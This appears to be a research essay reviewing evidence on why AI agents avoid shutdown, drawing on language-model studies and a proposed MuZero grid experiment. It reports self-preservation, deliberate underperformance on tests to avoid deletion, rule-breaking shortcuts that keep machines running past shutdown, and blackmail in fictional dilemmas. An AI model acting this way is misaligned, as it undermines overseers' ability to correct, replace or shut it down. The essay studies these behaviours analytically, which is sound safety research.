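An agent that plans for a reward at the end of a task loses the most if it is stopped just before it finishes, because discounting reduces a reward less when it is closer. Failures in the software repairs fit this pattern, rising from 0.3% early in the recordings to 1.2% late. In the command-line tasks, failures instead peaked around the middle and fell to 1.9% by the end, largely because Qwen called fewer of the late requests suspicious.

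### What the models appear to protect

Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates in tests where the agent has to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or report its own fault. They ran 15 models through 142 scenarios and checked what each agent did from its tool calls. The rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates aren't comparable with those of Biyani and colleagues, who gave a direct order to stop and counted only shutdown.

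When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the desired outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Cases in which the agent cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all episodes, but those in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. A planner like MuZero would resemble the cases that cited the task, because its return stops at the end of the episode and deletion afterwards doesn't reduce it. The cases about the agent's own fate look more like the behavior of a character that fears death, or of an agent with a goal that extends beyond the conversation. Zhang and colleagues warn that a stated reason may not be the real one.

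Some pairs of scenarios differed only in who or what would be harmed. Agents deliberately failed a short knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and erase its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. So the same behaviour can protect the agent in one scenario and other people in another.

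Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether models break rules because doing so is useful. Ten models worked on seven computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task the shortcut would keep a machine running past its planned shutdown, and in another it would take money from another team's budget. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these.

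When the approved procedure couldn't work, the rate rose from 2% to 18%. When the researchers permitted the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points more often if it helped than if it was useless. Adding a threat to the agent's existence had almost no effect. These results fit an agent that takes a shortcut because it helps with the task. Similarly, a planner in Lang's test should use the earplugs only when it has a goal to reach.

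This pattern also fits an agent that imitates people. Employees and characters in novels tend to break rules when they gain something by it, not when it is pointless. A model that had copied their behaviour well would do the same. This is the main obstacle to finding the cause from language models' behaviour alone, and the main reason to test an agent that has no people to imitate.

### Where the behaviour could come from

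*The Persona Selection Model* by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gives a detailed version of the role-play explanation. In this account, a language model first learns to predict text, which requires simulating the people and machines in it. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. In one example, the researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 in which the Assistant was careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in the later training encouraged this goal. They leave open how much of a model's behaviour the character explains.

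In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of such writing directly by training language models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. The models then answered questions, some about avoiding shutdown, by choosing between an acceptable option and a harmful one. A model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful option 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for a model trained with most writing about AI removed, 51% with added documents about misbehaving AI, and 9% with added documents about well-behaved AI.

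Writing about AI clearly affects these answers, but the remaining 31% doesn't measure a drive that exists without stories. Each question has two options, so random guessing would choose the harmful one half the time. The filter also left in what people have written about their own survival. The added documents about misbehaving AI made no difference on a second set of questions, which used scenarios the documents didn't cover.

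*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recalls that models from several companies took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, in some cases to avoid shutdown. Anthropic believes the original source of this behaviour in its own models was similar writing, internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). The company's most effective remedy was to teach the model why such actions are wrong. That could suppress the behaviour whatever its origin, so its success is weak evidence about the source.

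Training on text alone can lead a language model to argue for being kept running. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small language model on single answers that argued for an assistant's continued operation. In one, the assistant concedes that it isn't biologically alive and then explains what would be lost if it were shut down. The researchers tested the model in 36 longer conversations about events such as shutdown and replacement. The effect was strongest when the training answers gave the most explicit reasons in the first person. In one conversation, a university's help-desk assistant kept recommending that the university keep it running through a system change, though the user had repeatedly asked for just a short note. It didn't refuse or deceive anyone. The researchers instilled this trait on purpose,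 so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary text has the same effect.

Reinforcement learning is the other obvious source, because it trains a model to get reward. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think from successive points in its training. They used another model to flag answers that showed self-preservation, deception or similar behaviour. It flagged 19 answers from before preference training and reinforcement learning, 35 from early in reinforcement learning, and 9 from the end. In a larger model of the same family, the count fell from 27 to 17.

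If training on reward steadily strengthened such behaviour, the count should have kept rising. But a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak, and evading shutdown was one of six kinds of behaviour tested. Alparslan and colleagues point out that this training, which rewarded correct answers in areas such as maths and code, gives a model little direct incentive to preserve itself. The small language model that Cullen and colleagues trained did have such an incentive, and it always chose the button that postponed shutdown.

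### What an agent without text rules out

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of self-preservation in language models and concluded that role play and instruction-following could still explain the results of both. Neither could explain the behaviour of a MuZero or DreamerV3 agent that learned only from its own runs. Such an agent has never encountered stories or characters to imitate. It receives no instructions in words, so it can't misread them or doubt who wrote them. It also can't suspect that the shutdown is only a test, as a language model might.

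The agent could still exploit a gap in its reward. Lang's agent loses reward for moving during an alert but not for silencing it, so the reward doesn't quite match what the designer wants. This resembles the maths experiment, in which the models had a task to finish and no clear statement that shutdown came first. Testing an agent that receives no text rules out misunderstood instructions as a cause, but not an incomplete objective.

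The designer also influences the result by supplying earplugs, an idea from a human story about evading an alarm. The earplugs affect what the agent can do, but whether it uses them, and at what distance from the goal, depends on its own training.

An agent trained without text could still block the shutdown signal out of habit, by mistake, or because it was drawn to novelty, so the proposed test needs its controls. An agent that learned during a single long life could fail to block the signal because it underestimated the risk.

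If MuZero learned to block a stop signal, that would show that shutdown avoidance can arise without stories about machines that resist shutdown. Such stories could still be the reason a particular language model avoids shutdown. Both causes could also apply to the same model, if it was trained on these stories and then earned more reward in training by keeping going.

### Objections to the experiment

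If an agent practised with the switch and earned more reward by disabling it, a sceptic could fairly say that it was built to maximise reward and did so, and that nothing has emerged. Lang's agent has had no such practice, so it has to apply what it learned about the earplugs to a new case. Its designers can't assume it will, because MuZero had trouble with changed goals and Rainbow failed to press the button. We can calculate what a perfect agent would do, but we have to train a real one to find out whether it does the same.

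A sceptic who still finds a positive result obvious has accepted that planning can lead to shutdown avoidance. They may still dispute how common this is and whether it explains how language models behave.

Another objection, based on Thornley's remark about MuZero, is that the experiment might only reveal what the designer put in. MuZero's games contain no off-switch, so a designer has to add one, make it predictable and give the agent a way to block it. Thornley contrasts MuZero with an imagined robot that knows people can shut it down and is able to interfere. An agent counts as "knowing" this if it acts as if it did, just as MuZero acts as if it knows that rooks are worth more than knights. The experiment adds both conditions, the knowledge and the ability to interfere, to test whether the agent then avoids shutdown.

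Language models outside the laboratory have already read about shutdown, and companies already give them tools that could affect it. But if the agent in the experiment blocks the shutdown signal in 90% of runs, that figure applies to a switch that the designer made easy to block. It doesn't estimate how often agents would avoid shutdown elsewhere.

The agent's own hardware is a harder problem than a stop inside the game, because MuZero's model covers the grid and not the computer that runs MuZero. If someone unplugs that computer, the agent receives no final observation, and its program may never store the unfinished episode, so it has nothing to learn from. But once an agent's model predicts that an event will end its rewards, the agent calculates a lower return, whether the event happens on a grid or at a power socket.

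The experiment can therefore test how an agent responds to a predicted stop, but not whether it would discover that it runs on a computer. A language model can learn about servers and power supplies from text without ever losing power. A robot that can see its real off-switch through its camera would be a closer comparison, if its program records what happens when someone presses the switch.

Small games may also be a poor guide to large systems. A larger model might notice a switch that MuZero misses, or understand why people want to use it. The evidence from language models is mixed. In the maths experiment, the three most capable models resisted most. But Zhang and colleagues found one of their highest rates, 61%, in Claude Haiku 5.5 and one of their lowest in Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model from the same company.

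A small game is well suited to studying what causes shutdown avoidance because the experimenter can calculate the best policy, inspect every prediction and repeat the training many times. None of this is practical with a large language model. The experimenter can also train networks of several sizes on the same grids to see whether avoidance becomes more or less common as size increases. That would show a trend over the sizes tested, but extending it to a system millions of times larger would still be a guess.

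### Three separate claims

People who discuss such an experiment could easily run together three claims:

- Planning with a learned world model can lead an agent to avoid shutdown.
- Agents that plan in this way usually avoid shutdown.
- Language models avoid shutdown because they work out what it would cost them.

A positive result would mainly support the claim that planning can lead an agent to avoid being shut down. One agent is enough to show this, provided that the result holds across many training runs and the controls rule out habit and error. A negative result couldn't refute the claim, since a different agent might succeed, or the same agent might succeed with an easier switch. It would be evidence against the claim only if the agent's model predicted what the earplugs do and its search tried using them.

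To test the claim that planners usually avoid shutdown, a researcher would have to collect many environments without regard to whether they favour blocking shutdown, then count how often blocking benefits the agent and how often agents do it. Lang's grid is a favourable case, because its designer chose it so that blocking would often benefit the agent. A positive result on the grid therefore adds only a little support for the claim. Negative results would be stronger evidence against it if they came from several agents whose world models had passed every check, since agents that don't avoid shutdown in a favourable case probably won't in harder ones.

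Either result would change a reasonable person's opinion about language models only slightly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that language models avoid shutdown because they calculate what they would lose. They expect MuZero to block the shutdown signal with a probability of 90% if this is true and 80% if it is false, since a reward maximiser would probably block it in either case. Their 30% then rises to about 33% if MuZero blocks the signal and falls to about 18% if it doesn't. Someone who had read about MuZero's trouble with changed goals might replace the 90% and 80% with 40% and 30%. Starting from the same 30% chance, they would move to about 36% if MuZero blocks the signal and about 27% if it doesn't.

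These probabilities are invented, but the reason they change only slightly applies beyond this example. MuZero and a language model differ in what they learn from, how they choose actions and whether they follow instructions, so what one does is only weak evidence about why the other does something similar.

Testing one more architecture would not establish a claim about all of them either. If a researcher picked one at random from all architectures that plan, and it avoided shutdown, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with only 5% of them doing so. If two out of two avoided shutdown, that minimum would rise to 22%, and with ten out of ten it would be 74%. Reaching 95% would take 59 in a row. Twenty networks trained with MuZero's method count as one architecture here. MuZero and Dreamer also suit the experiment unusually well, so they are not a random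 sample.

Agents that expect only negative rewards have no reason to avoid shutdown. Neither do agents whose programs record shutdowns as time limits and apply the usual correction for them. It would therefore be false to claim that every planner learns to avoid shutdown.

Researchers could learn more about language models by experimenting on them directly. They could train one model on ordinary text and another on text without stories about AI, as Tice and colleagues did. They could then train two versions of each further, one where shutdown reduces reward and one where it doesn't. If the model trained on filtered text avoided shutdown only when shutdown reduced reward, the reward would be the likely cause. If the model trained on ordinary text avoided shutdown even when its reward was unaffected, the text would be the likely cause. To find out whether a model was calculating or acting from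 habit, the researchers would still have to test it with a kind of switch it had never practised on.
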